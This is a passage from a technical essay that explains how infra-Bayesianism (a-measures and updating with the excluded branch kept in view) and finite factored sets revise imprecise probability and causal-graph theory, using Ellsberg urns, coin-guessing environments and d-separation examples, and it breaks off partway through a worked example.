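# How infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets revise imprecise probability and causal graphs

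## Sets of probabilities and causal graphs as starting points

Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets are mathematical frameworks for describing agents that learn, reason and act. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is a theory of belief and decision in which a set of probability distributions, with some extra information attached, replaces the single distribution of Bayesian statistics. Scott Garrabrant presented finite factored sets in 2021 as a way to infer temporal order from statistical data. All three were researching how to align advanced AI with human aims, and they started from mathematics developed for other purposes. Kosoy and Appel started from imprecise probability, a family of theories that statisticians, economists and philosophers use when the evidence does not justify exact numbers. Garrabrant started from the theory of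 causal graphs, diagrams of variables joined by arrows, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made into a general tool for reasoning about cause and effect.

A theory of agents often needs mathematics that is close to what already exists, which researchers can either adapt or replace with something new. Causal influence diagrams adapt Pearl's graphs. They label some nodes as an agent's decisions and others as its goals, and the existing theorems about graphs still hold. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, is a new invention that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this because it treats every logical truth as certain. Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets lie somewhere between adaptation and invention. Specialists in imprecise probability and causal graphs, respectively,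 would recognize the parts, but the changes are large enough that they could not assume the old theorems still hold.

### Why the authors wanted a change

A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses on the list. Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, recalls a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that shows how much this assumption buys. If the prior gives the truth any positive probability, however small, the learner's predictions eventually match what it observes, so long as it keeps to the same policy. (It may still be wrong about what would have happened had it acted otherwise.)

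Gelb uses a coin to show what can happen without realizability. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, with one fixed but unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. It then predicts by Laplace's rule of succession: after s heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, none of the learner's hypotheses describes them, but its prediction still settles at one half, the best approximation available. The prediction does not settle if the flips come in blocks of doubling length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven flips and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or two thirds, but the next eight flips are all tails. After those, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips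 are all heads. More data do not help, because at the end of every block the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that will not occur in the next block.

Appel, writing as Diffractor, argues in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that if the environment is computationally more complex than the learner, the learner cannot use any hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly, so a longer list of hypotheses would not be enough. An agent in the real world is always in this position, because the world contains the agent itself and can contain other agents that are more complex still. Classical guarantees that don't require realizability exist for learning from a fixed data set or a stream of data. Diffractor found few for reinforcement learning, where the learner's own actions affect what it sees and what reward it gets.

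One reader of Gelb's article objected that a learner can confirm a hypothesis without being able to simulate it. For example, a learner might have to tell which of two rules assigns a number to each network of points and links. The first rule gives the size of the largest group of points that all link to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Nobody knows a feasible way to compute either number in general. But if the learner can choose its own test cases, it can ask for the number assigned to a network of n points that are all linked to one another. The answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone in the discussion accepted the example but replied that it matters little, because it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also contains an exact description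 of the universe. That seems right. Still, the exchange shows that limits on simulation alone do not establish the case against realizability, which rests on a judgment about how rich real environments are.

A more modest aim is to learn some property of the environment and leave the rest open. Diffractor's example is a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may follow a pattern far too hard for the learner to compute, and the hypothesis does not constrain them. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every other bit is 0, rather than a single distribution. So Kosoy and Appel needed a theory in which hypotheses are sets of distributions.

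Garrabrant was dissatisfied for different reasons. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, a transcript of his introductory talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says he wants to reduce existential risk by becoming less confused about intelligence, optimization and agency. A sophisticated agent describes the same situation at several levels of detail. It may describe a road by the position of every car, by the number of cars, or simply as busy or quiet. The positions determine the number, and the number determines the label. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, he remarked that inferring causes from data works much worse when some variables are functions of others. In his slides, he also complains that causal inference usually starts from the words "given a collection of variables". He calls this cheating,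 because somebody must already have divided the world into those variables without learning how from the statistics.

### From one probability to a set of probabilities

The Bayesian account of belief starts with a set Ω of possible worlds. A proposition is a subset of Ω, the set of worlds in which it is true. A belief state is a function P that gives every proposition a number between 0 and 1 and gives Ω the number 1. P is additive, meaning that P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) if X and Y cannot both be true. When an agent learns E, it replaces P(X) with P(X | E) = P(X and E)/P(E). It chooses the option with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward across worlds, weighted by their probabilities.

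In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that this account cannot reproduce. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the version with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 if a ball drawn from urn I is red, and bet B pays $100 if it is black. Bets C and D are the same bets on a ball drawn from urn II, with C on red and D on black. People usually value A and B equally, and C and D equally, but they value C less than A.

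For a Bayesian who values money linearly, each bet is worth $100 times the probability of winning it. If the Bayesian gives red in urn II probability q, bet C is worth $100q and bet D is worth $100(1 − q), so together they are worth $100. Bets A and B are also worth $100 together, so both bets on urn I cannot be worth more than both bets on urn II. The argument does not assume that the Bayesian treats the two colors alike.

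The uncertainty about urn II is an example of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight: uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. Imprecise probability represents it by a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that along with any two distributions the set contains every mixture of them, and closed means that it contains its own boundary. For a draw with two possible colors, a credal set is just an interval of values for q. The lower expectation of a quantity f, given a credal set K, is the smallest expected value of f over the members of K:

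lower expectation of f = min of E_P(f) over all P in K.

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation. Suppose the interval for urn II runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case for bet C is q = 0.4, so the bet is worth $40. The worst case for bet D is q = 0.6, so that bet is also worth 100 × (1 − 0.6) = $40. The composition of urn I is known, so its credal set contains only 0.5, and bets A and B are worth $50 each. Ellsberg's subjects tend to give these valuations, which favor neither red nor black.

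Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a variant with one urn, which holds 90 marbles: 30 red and 60 blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single probabilities r, b and y fit both preferences, because the first requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y and hence b > r. Now let r be 1/3 and let b range from 0 to 2/3. The lower probability is 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "blue or yellow", so the maximin rule yields both preferences. These lower probabilities are not additive, since blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 but "blue or yellow" has 2/3. A proof that splits a problem into cases and adds up the expectations will therefore not, in general, work for lower expectations.

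According to the Encyclopedia article, many studies have found the pattern Ellsberg described, but it is by no means universal, and some later experiments suggest that it is rarer than people thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a rival explanation in 2009: people who offer bets in ordinary life may have some advantage, and a Bayesian who suspects this could choose as Ellsberg's subjects do. This debate matters little to infra-Bayesianism, because Kosoy and Appel need sets of distributions to express hypotheses like "every other bit is 0" rather than to describe people.

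The theory of sets of probabilities was well developed before infra-Bayesianism. From the 1970s on, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a rational person's beliefs can be indeterminate, which he distinguished from having a precise belief and failing to identify it by introspection. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley built a theory of statistics on lower expectations, interpreting the lower expectation of a bet as the most a person is prepared to pay for it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave the maximin rule its own foundation. They weakened one of the standard Bayesian axioms about preference, added an axiom of aversion to uncertainty, and proved that anyone who satisfies the resulting axioms chooses as if by maximizing the lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of priors.

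Lower expectations can be easy to calculate. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives an example with three blood groups, A, B and O. The distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) gets a weight of two thirds, and the remaining third can be distributed in any way. The credal set is then a triangle with corners (3/6, 1/6, 2/6), (1/6, 3/6, 2/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 4/6). A function f that is 1 for group A, 0 for B and −1 for O has expected values of 1/6, −1/6 and −1/2 at these corners, so its lower expectation is −1/2. Although the set contains infinitely many distributions, it is enough to check the corners, because an expected value is linear in the distribution and a linear function on a triangle takes its minimum at a corner.

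Linearity also explains why only the closed convex hull of a set matters, the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Suppose that urn II holds either 25 red balls or 75, and nobody knows which. Two distributions represent this, and a bet on red has a lower expectation of $25. Adding all the mixtures of the two allows every probability of red from 0.25 to 0.75. The expected value under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected values, so it cannot fall below the smaller of them. Adding limit points does not lower the minimum either. Hence, as Kosoy observes, a set and its closed convex hull are equivalent for every practical purpose.

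That is true if one chooses by maximin. Quaeghebeur warns that whether a set is convex and closed can affect decision rules. Levi's own rule, for example, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 on red from this urn, a bet that pays $100 on black, and $60 for certain. Under each of the two literal distributions, one of the bets has an expected value of $75, so the $60 is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. The hull also contains the distribution with q = 0.5, under which both bets are worth $50, so Levi's rule applied to the hull permits the $60. Maximin picks the $60 with either set.

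Adding the mixtures has another drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two distributions under which X and Y are independent, one where each proposition has probability 1/3 and one where each has probability 2/3. In the average of the two, X and Y are not independent, because they are true together with probability 5/18, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. So a credal set cannot express the belief that X and Y are independent but of unknown probability. This loss is tolerable in infra-Bayesianism because it evaluates options by their worst case.

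Under the maximin rule, an agent can also do better by randomizing, which a Bayesian never can. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either color is worth $40. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose the color wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so this plan is worth $50. Kosoy notes that deciding with a credal set is mathematically the same as playing a zero-sum game in which the agent picks an option and an opponent picks the distribution. The opponent need not exist; it represents the agent's caution about the part of its uncertainty that has no probability.

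Researchers can apply imprecise probability to learning without changing the theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) addresses models that are used on a different distribution from the one they were trained on. It represents the variation by a credal set inferred from several training sets, and derives bounds on a model's error for finite hypothesis spaces, both with and without realizability. Dropping the realizability assumption therefore does not by itself require a new way to represent beliefs. Kosoy and Appel objected instead to the standard update procedure, which conditions each member of the set on the evidence separately. An agent that updates this way and acts in stages may depart from the plan it judged best at the outset.

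### Causal graphs

A probability distribution describes which variables are statistically dependent, but not which cause which. Pearl's theory adds this information with a causal graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables and whose arrows represent direct causal influences. The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows.

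The Markov condition connects the graph with the data by requiring each variable, given the values of its parents, to be independent of every other variable that is not its descendant. Equivalently, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

The condition implies further independences, which the rule of d-separation identifies from the graph. The rule distinguishes three ways a path can pass through a middle variable M. In a chain, X → M → Y, X influences Y through M. An example is a switch that is on half the time, a relay that copies the switch correctly nine times in ten, and a lamp that copies the relay equally well. In a fork, X ← M → Y, M is a common cause, such as a relay that is on half the time and drives two lamps with the same reliability. In a collider, X → M ← Y, M is a common effect, such as a bell that rings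 nine times in ten if at least one of two fair coins shows heads, and one time in ten otherwise. In the following table, "on" also means heads or a ringing bell.

| Structure | Probability that Y is on, if X is on / off | The same, if M is known to be on |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: switch → relay → lamp | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Fork: lamp ← relay → lamp | 0.82 / 0.18 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Collider: coin → bell ← coin | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.9 |

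In the chain and the fork, X carries information about Y only while M is unknown. The collider behaves in the opposite way. The coins are independent until someone hears the bell. After that, if one coin shows tails, a head on the other is the likely explanation of the ringing.

A path between two variables X and Y is any sequence of links from X to Y, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of other variables, whose values are known, blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and the Markov condition implies that they are independent given Z.

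This reasoning goes from the graph to the data. Reasoning from the data to the graph requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the causal structure implies. Faithfulness can fail, as in a well-known example from Germund Hesslow. The contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly, but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would be independent of thrombosis in the data even though two causal routes connect them. The usual defense is that exact cancellation requires the strengths of the influences to satisfy an equation, and strengths drawn from a continuous range satisfy it with probability zero. This defense is plausible for the pill example, but it doesn't help when one variable is by definition a function of others, which is where Garrabrant departs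 from the established theory.

If we assume faithfulness, independence data can eliminate most of the candidates. There are 25 causal graphs on three labeled variables. Suppose that no unmeasured variable influences more than one of the three. If the data show that X and Y are independent of each other but dependent given M, with no other independence, only the collider fits. The data then determine the direction of both arrows, so X and Y must come before M. If the only independence is between X and Y given M, three graphs fit: the chain from X to Y, the chain from Y to X, and the fork. More observations will not separate them. In the table above, for example, the chain and the fork give every combination of values exactly the same probability. If there is no independence at all, six graphs remain, one for each order of the variables, and the data do not determine the direction of any arrow.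 Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that, in general, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two parents are not linked.

### Variables as partitions

All of this begins from a list of variables, and a variable can be described as a partition of the set of possible worlds. A partition divides a set into nonempty, non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole set. For example, two coin tosses give four possible worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT. The variable "first toss" divides them into {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, so two worlds lie in the same part exactly when the first toss comes out the same in both. Conversely, every partition defines a variable, whose value in a given world is the part that contains that world. Ramana Kumar, in a comment in *finite factored sets lw transcript with running commentary*,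 suggests thinking of a partition as a function that returns the value a variable takes in the observed world, much as a measurement does. The partition doesn't depend on the names of the values, so writing 1 and 0 for heads and tails leaves it unchanged.

One partition is finer than another if each of its parts lies inside a part of the other, which means that the first variable determines the second. The number of heads in two tosses, with parts {HH}, {HT, TH} and {TT}, is finer than whether the tosses agree, with parts {HH, TT} and {HT, TH}. A partition with a single part is trivial and represents a variable that always takes the same value.

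The four possible worlds for two coin tosses can be partitioned in 15 ways, and each partition is a variable. A textbook would name two of these variables, the first toss and the second, but nothing in the set itself singles them out. We could instead take "first toss" and "do the tosses agree?" as basic and work out the second toss from them. Statistics may not settle the choice either, because if the coin is fair, any two of these three variables are independent. An account that begins with the words "given a collection of variables" assumes that this choice has already been made. The two established theories both start from a set of possible worlds, but imprecise probability concerns the weights an agent puts on those worlds, while causal graphs concern the ways of dividing them up.

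### How to judge a departure

One test of a change to either theory is what it makes expressible. Credal sets pass this test against single distributions, since they distinguish urn II from urn I. A framework can pass it and still be of little use, so a second test is what has been proved about the framework. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins and the guarantee behind d-separation set a high standard here. A third test is how much computation the framework needs. A lower expectation over a triangle takes three sums, and a program can check d-separation in time proportional to the size of the graph, but a set of distributions over long histories may have more corners than any computer could list. The last test is which older results no longer apply directly. Lower expectations do not add up across cases, and convex sets do not preserve independence, so theorems whose proofs relied on those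 properties need new proofs or must be given up.

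## Updating a set of probabilities without contradicting earlier plans

An agent that will learn something before it acts can decide in two ways. It can plan in advance what to do after each possible observation, or it can wait for the observation, update its beliefs and pick the option that then looks best. Dynamic consistency means that the choice made after updating agrees with the plan judged best beforehand. An agent that updates a single probability distribution by Bayes' rule is always dynamically consistent, because the expected reward of a plan is a sum with one term for each possible observation, and maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayes' rule, because no other way of revising a single distribution has this property.

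The lower expectation of a plan does not split into separate terms like this, and Kovach (2021) observes that an agent using the maximin rule has no obvious way to update. The standard procedure, which economists call full Bayesian updating, is to condition every member of the credal set on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version drops any member that assigned the evidence probability zero.

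### How conditioning overturns a good plan

Diffractor shows what can go wrong with two environments. In both, someone tosses a fair coin, the agent sees how it lands and says "heads" or "tails", and a reward follows. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. Without randomizing, it has four possible plans:

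| Answer to heads | Answer to tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5. If the coin shows heads, conditioning keeps both environments, because heads had a probability of one half in each. Saying "heads" then pays 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the two answers look equally good. But saying "heads" departs from the best plan and lowers the guarantee, calculated from the start, to at most 0.25.

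A small change to the example turns the tie into an outright reversal. Suppose REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 instead of 0 for answering heads with "heads". Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, and no plan that answers heads with "heads" guarantees more than 0.3. But after conditioning on heads, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" has a worst case of 0, so the agent says "heads". It would have done better not to look at the coin, because it would then have had to give the same answer in both cases and would have chosen "tails". An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 0.2 of reward to avoid looking. Hanany and Klibanoff count this among the reasons to want dynamic consistency, which ensures that information never has negative value.

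Diffractor considers only deterministic plans, partly because a randomized plan requires random bits that the environment cannot observe. If the agent can randomize, "tails" is still the best answer to tails, since it does at least as well as "heads" in both environments, but the best answer to heads changes. Let p be the probability of answering heads with "tails". The plan is worth 1 − p/2 in COPY and 1/4 + p/2 in REVERSE HEADS. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/4, so the best plan guarantees 0.625. An agent that conditions both environments on heads will choose p = 1/2 instead, because this maximizes the smaller of 1 − p and p, and the whole plan will then guarantee only 0.5. So if randomizing is allowed, planning and conditioning strictly conflict even in the original example.

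### Keeping track of the other branch

Conditioning discards what the agent would have received if the coin had shown tails, and this amount differs between the environments. Suppose the agent knows that it would have answered tails with "tails". That branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, answering heads with "heads" gives an expected reward of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Answering with "tails" gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is the better answer because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for "heads".

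The result depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. If it would have answered tails with "heads", that branch contributes 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The best answer to heads is then "heads", which has a worst case of 0.25, compared with 0 for the other answer. This is correct given the mistake on the other branch, but it means the update can't fix a bad plan. An agent that intends always to say "heads" is guaranteed 0.25, and changing only one of its two answers never raises this. It has to compare whole plans at the start, and the update then keeps it from abandoning the one it chose.

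To let an agent update without contradicting its earlier plans, Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution in its beliefs with an a-measure, a pair (m, b). The scaled probability measure m gives each possible world a nonnegative weight, and these weights need not add up to 1. The nonnegative constant b records the value already settled on branches that have been ruled out. Under (m, b), the value of a reward function f is the sum of f(w)m(w) over all worlds w, plus b. The lower expectation of f is the smallest such value over the set of a-measures. A credal set is the special case in which the weights in each m add up to 1 and every b is 0. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain closure and normalization conditions.

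To update on an event E, the agent also needs a function g, which gives the reward it would have received in each world outside E. Diffractor divides the update into two steps. The raw update replaces each pair (m, b) with

(m restricted to E, b + the sum of g(w)m(w) over all worlds w outside E).

When the coin shows heads, COPY and REVERSE HEADS each keep a total weight of 0.5, but COPY gets the constant 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS gets the constant 0.25. The raw update doesn't scale the weights back up to 1, because they determine how much the agent's next choice affects its expected reward under each member of the set. If one member gave the observation a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the choice has nine times as much effect under the first, a difference that conditioning each member would erase.

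The second step, renormalization, puts the values back on a scale where a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1. All rewards are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. Write V(f, g) for the lower expectation, before the update, of receiving f in E and g outside it. The updated value of f is

[V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

In the example, V(0, g) = min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25 and V(1, g) = min(1, 0.75) = 0.75. The updated value of "tails" is therefore (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5, and that of "heads" is (0.25 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0. Renormalization subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it preserves the ranking of the options. The formula fails if the denominator is 0, meaning that nothing the agent could receive in E would improve its worst case. Bayes' rule similarly fails for an event of probability zero.

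For a single distribution P, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Here V(f, g) = P(E)E_P(f | E) + c, where c is the contribution from outside E. The term c cancels, so the numerator is P(E)E_P(f | E) and the denominator is P(E). Their ratio is E_P(f | E), the ordinary conditional expectation, which does not depend on g. With several distributions, c can vary from one to another, and different options can have their worst cases under different distributions, so in general g does not cancel.

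The denominator acts as the probability of E. If the agent starts from a credal set, the denominator equals the lowest probability that any member gives to E when g is 0 everywhere, and the highest when g is 1 everywhere. An agent may also have a prior over several hypotheses, each an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating this mixture is the same as updating each hypothesis and reweighting it by its own denominator, just as a Bayesian reweights hypotheses by the probability they gave to the data.

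The constant cannot be avoided by choosing a suitable credal set after the update, because no set of probability distributions can reproduce the updated values in this example. After heads, a bet that pays 1 in REVERSE HEADS and 0 in COPY has an updated value of 0.5. If the payment falls from 1 to 0.5, the raw values are 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the updated value is still 0.5. With a credal set, halving every payment always halves the lower expectation, so the value would have to fall to 0.25.

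### Whether the result is still a belief

Bayesians separate belief from utility, so two people with opposite interests can agree on the probability of rain. The infra-Bayesian update uses g, which depends on the agent's utility function and its plan for situations that did not occur, so one can object that the result is no longer purely a belief.

Hanany and Klibanoff study a version of Ellsberg's one-urn problem that shows how large the effect can be. The urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent's credal set gives black a probability of 1/3 and red any probability from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent receives 1 for correctly betting on black or red.

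Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 and planning to bet on red guarantees 1/4, so black is better. If a yellow ball pays 1, betting on black guarantees only 7/12, because yellow may be rare. Betting on red guarantees 2/3, the known share of red and yellow together, so red is better. Full Bayesian updating ignores what yellow would have paid. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, black's lower probability is 4/9 and red's is 3/7 in both cases. The agent therefore bets on black in both, which contradicts its earlier plan when yellow pays 1.

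The infra-Bayesian rule follows the best plan in both cases. But under this rule, the value of a bet on black depends on a prize the agent can no longer win. After the same evidence about the ball, the bet is worth 4/7 if yellow would have paid nothing and 4/9 if yellow would have paid 1.

The reply is that this dependence comes from the maximin rule, not from a-measures. Hanany and Klibanoff, following the economist Mark Machina, point out that if an agent's preferences cannot be separated branch by branch, a consistent update must depend on more than the observed event. An agent asked only for its beliefs can also keep and condition its original credal set, which contains no rewards. This is a good defense of the rule as a guide to action, but agents with different aims still could not share the updated object as a report of the evidence.

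### Rules that economists already had

Kosoy has said that the correct update rule already appeared in the economics literature, referring to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991, published in a journal in 1993). *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* defines several update rules for agents without a single prior. Horie (2016) states one of them formally in *Bayesian Updating for Complementarily Additive Beliefs under Ambiguity*. The rule starts by fixing an act h, which assigns an outcome to every possible world. After learning an event E, the agent prefers act f to act f′ exactly if it previously preferred "f in E and h outside E" to "f′ in E and h outside E".

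For a maximin agent, this means comparing V(f, h) with V(f′, h). If h gives the rewards g outside E, Kosoy and Appel make the same comparison, since renormalization does not affect the ranking. So Kosoy is right about the form of the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler did not have the representation by a-measures, because they worked directly with an agent's preferences.

Whether the rule is dynamically consistent depends on h, and it is consistent if h is the agent's own plan. But according to *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002), Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for setting h to the best possible prize. The agent then treats E as a disappointment, as if the best outcome would have occurred if E had not, and they thought this pessimism suited someone averse to uncertainty. They showed that, for agents that can be described both by a set of priors and by a single non-additive probability,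 the rule with this h agrees with a maximum likelihood procedure, which keeps only the distributions that gave E the highest probability and conditions those on E.

This version fails in the coin example. Both environments gave heads the same probability, so the agent keeps both, and its two answers still tie. If REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 for answering heads with "heads", the agent again abandons its plan. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* shows more generally that this rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler justified by maximum likelihood, is in general not optimal by the agent's original preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff credit Machina and Schmeidler (1992) with the version in which h is the act the agent originally chose. The equivalence Kosoy claims therefore holds for a family of rules in the 1993 paper, but not for the member of that family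 that the paper recommends.

Hanany and Klibanoff found another way to stay consistent with earlier plans. Their rules condition only some of the distributions, so the result is still a credal set. In the urn example, the agent can keep the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red if yellow would have paid nothing, and those under which red is at least as likely as black if yellow would have paid 1.

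The drawback is that the selection can depend on which options are available. Suppose the agent may also take a payment of 19/36 instead of betting, provided that the ball is not yellow. The best plans remain the same, but conditioning must now give black a probability of at least 19/36 in one case and at most 17/36 in the other. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that every dynamically consistent rule has this dependence if it turns one maximin agent with a credal set into another. The theorem does not apply to Kosoy and Appel's rule because the updated agent no longer has a credal set. Their rule requires the reward on the excluded branches but not the list of available options.

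### Beliefs for which conditioning is safe

One can restrict the beliefs instead of changing the update, as Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider did in 2003 with a condition called rectangularity. A credal set is rectangular for an event E if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probability for E, another's conditional probabilities within E and a third's conditional probabilities outside E. The agent can then find the worst case within E and outside E separately, and afterward find the worst probability for E. Conditioning every member is dynamically consistent as long as the set is rectangular for the events the agent might observe.

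The set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS is not rectangular, because it contains no environment that gives the same rewards as REVERSE HEADS after heads and COPY after tails, or the other way around. If we add these two environments, always saying "tails" guarantees only 0.25, since the worst case is now COPY after heads and REVERSE HEADS after tails. Matching the coin also guarantees 0.25. The two answers to heads still look equally good after conditioning, and now they are equally good. Adding the environments therefore makes the agent's choices consistent, but it halves the original guarantee by including environments that the agent had not considered possible.

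Rectangularity has a major practical use in robust Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robust version replaces each of these distributions with a set K(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. If the worst case for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others, an agent can find its best plan by working backward from the last step:

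value of s = max over a of min over P in K(s, a) of [reward for a in s + E_P(value of the next state)].

The agent never needs to list whole histories or remember what it would have received on other branches. For some useful kinds of sets, this takes only slightly more computation than ordinary planning.

A rectangular set cannot represent an unknown quantity that stays the same. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, the probability of drawing red, q, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and two balls are drawn with replacement. A bet pays $50 if the first ball is red and another $50 if the second is black. Since q is the same for both draws, the bet's expected value is 50q + 50(1 − q) = $50 whatever q is. A rectangular set that allows the whole range at each draw also allows q to be 0.4 for the first draw and 0.6 for the second, which lowers the bet's worst-case expected value to $40. This is a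 serious limitation for a theory of learning, because a learner is often trying to discover a fixed feature of its environment.

### Accepting the inconsistency

Some theorists prefer to keep full Bayesian updating and give up dynamic consistency. Pires argues that a cautious agent should not discard a distribution unless it is sure that the distribution is wrong. She also derives full Bayesian updating from a condition weaker than dynamic consistency. If the agent is indifferent between a bet and a certain prize y after learning E, then beforehand it must have been indifferent between y and an arrangement that gives it the bet if E occurs and y otherwise. Given her other axioms, and if every prior gives E a positive probability, this condition holds exactly when the agent conditions every prior on E. The condition relates each bet to an equivalent certain prize but does not cover every pair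 of plans that have the same outcomes outside E, so it allows the reversals described above.

An agent can also anticipate its own inconsistency by predicting what it will want later and treating this as a constraint on its present choice. Hanany and Klibanoff trace this approach to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. When REVERSE HEADS gives 0.1 for answering heads with "heads", the agent foresees that it will answer this way, so the best guarantee it can expect is 0.3. Foresight does not recover the missing 0.2, but it lets the agent work out how much a binding commitment to say "tails" would be worth.

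Full Bayesian updating describes people's choices fairly well. *An Experimental Study of Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 1999) tested it against the maximum likelihood rule in an Ellsberg experiment, and Horie reports that almost two thirds of the subjects' choices fitted full Bayesian updating better. In a 2012 experiment that she also cites, more than 80 percent of the choices by ambiguity-averse subjects were consistent with it, and subjects were more inclined to ignore outcomes that could no longer occur than to stick to their plans. These findings don't count against Kosoy and Appel, who wanted a rule for agents whose performance can be guaranteed in advance. Such a guarantee is calculated for a whole plan and no longer applies if the agent abandons the plan partway through.

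## What an infradistribution is and which older objects it matches

In the coin example, no credal set could reproduce the agent's values after the update, so Kosoy and Appel needed infradistributions. The exact definition of an infradistribution determines when two sets of a-measures count as the same belief. It also lets us compare infradistributions with objects that statisticians, economists and financial mathematicians already had.

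### An example with two outcomes

Suppose someone draws a ball that may be red, black or yellow, and a yellow ball pays 0.5. The agent's credal set consists of two distributions and their mixtures. The first gives red, black and yellow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the raw update leaves (0.6, 0.3; 0.05) and (0.375, 0.225; 0.2). The first two numbers are the weights of red and black, and the last is the constant b. Renormalization subtracts 0.05 from each constant and divides everything by 0.75, which gives two a-measures:

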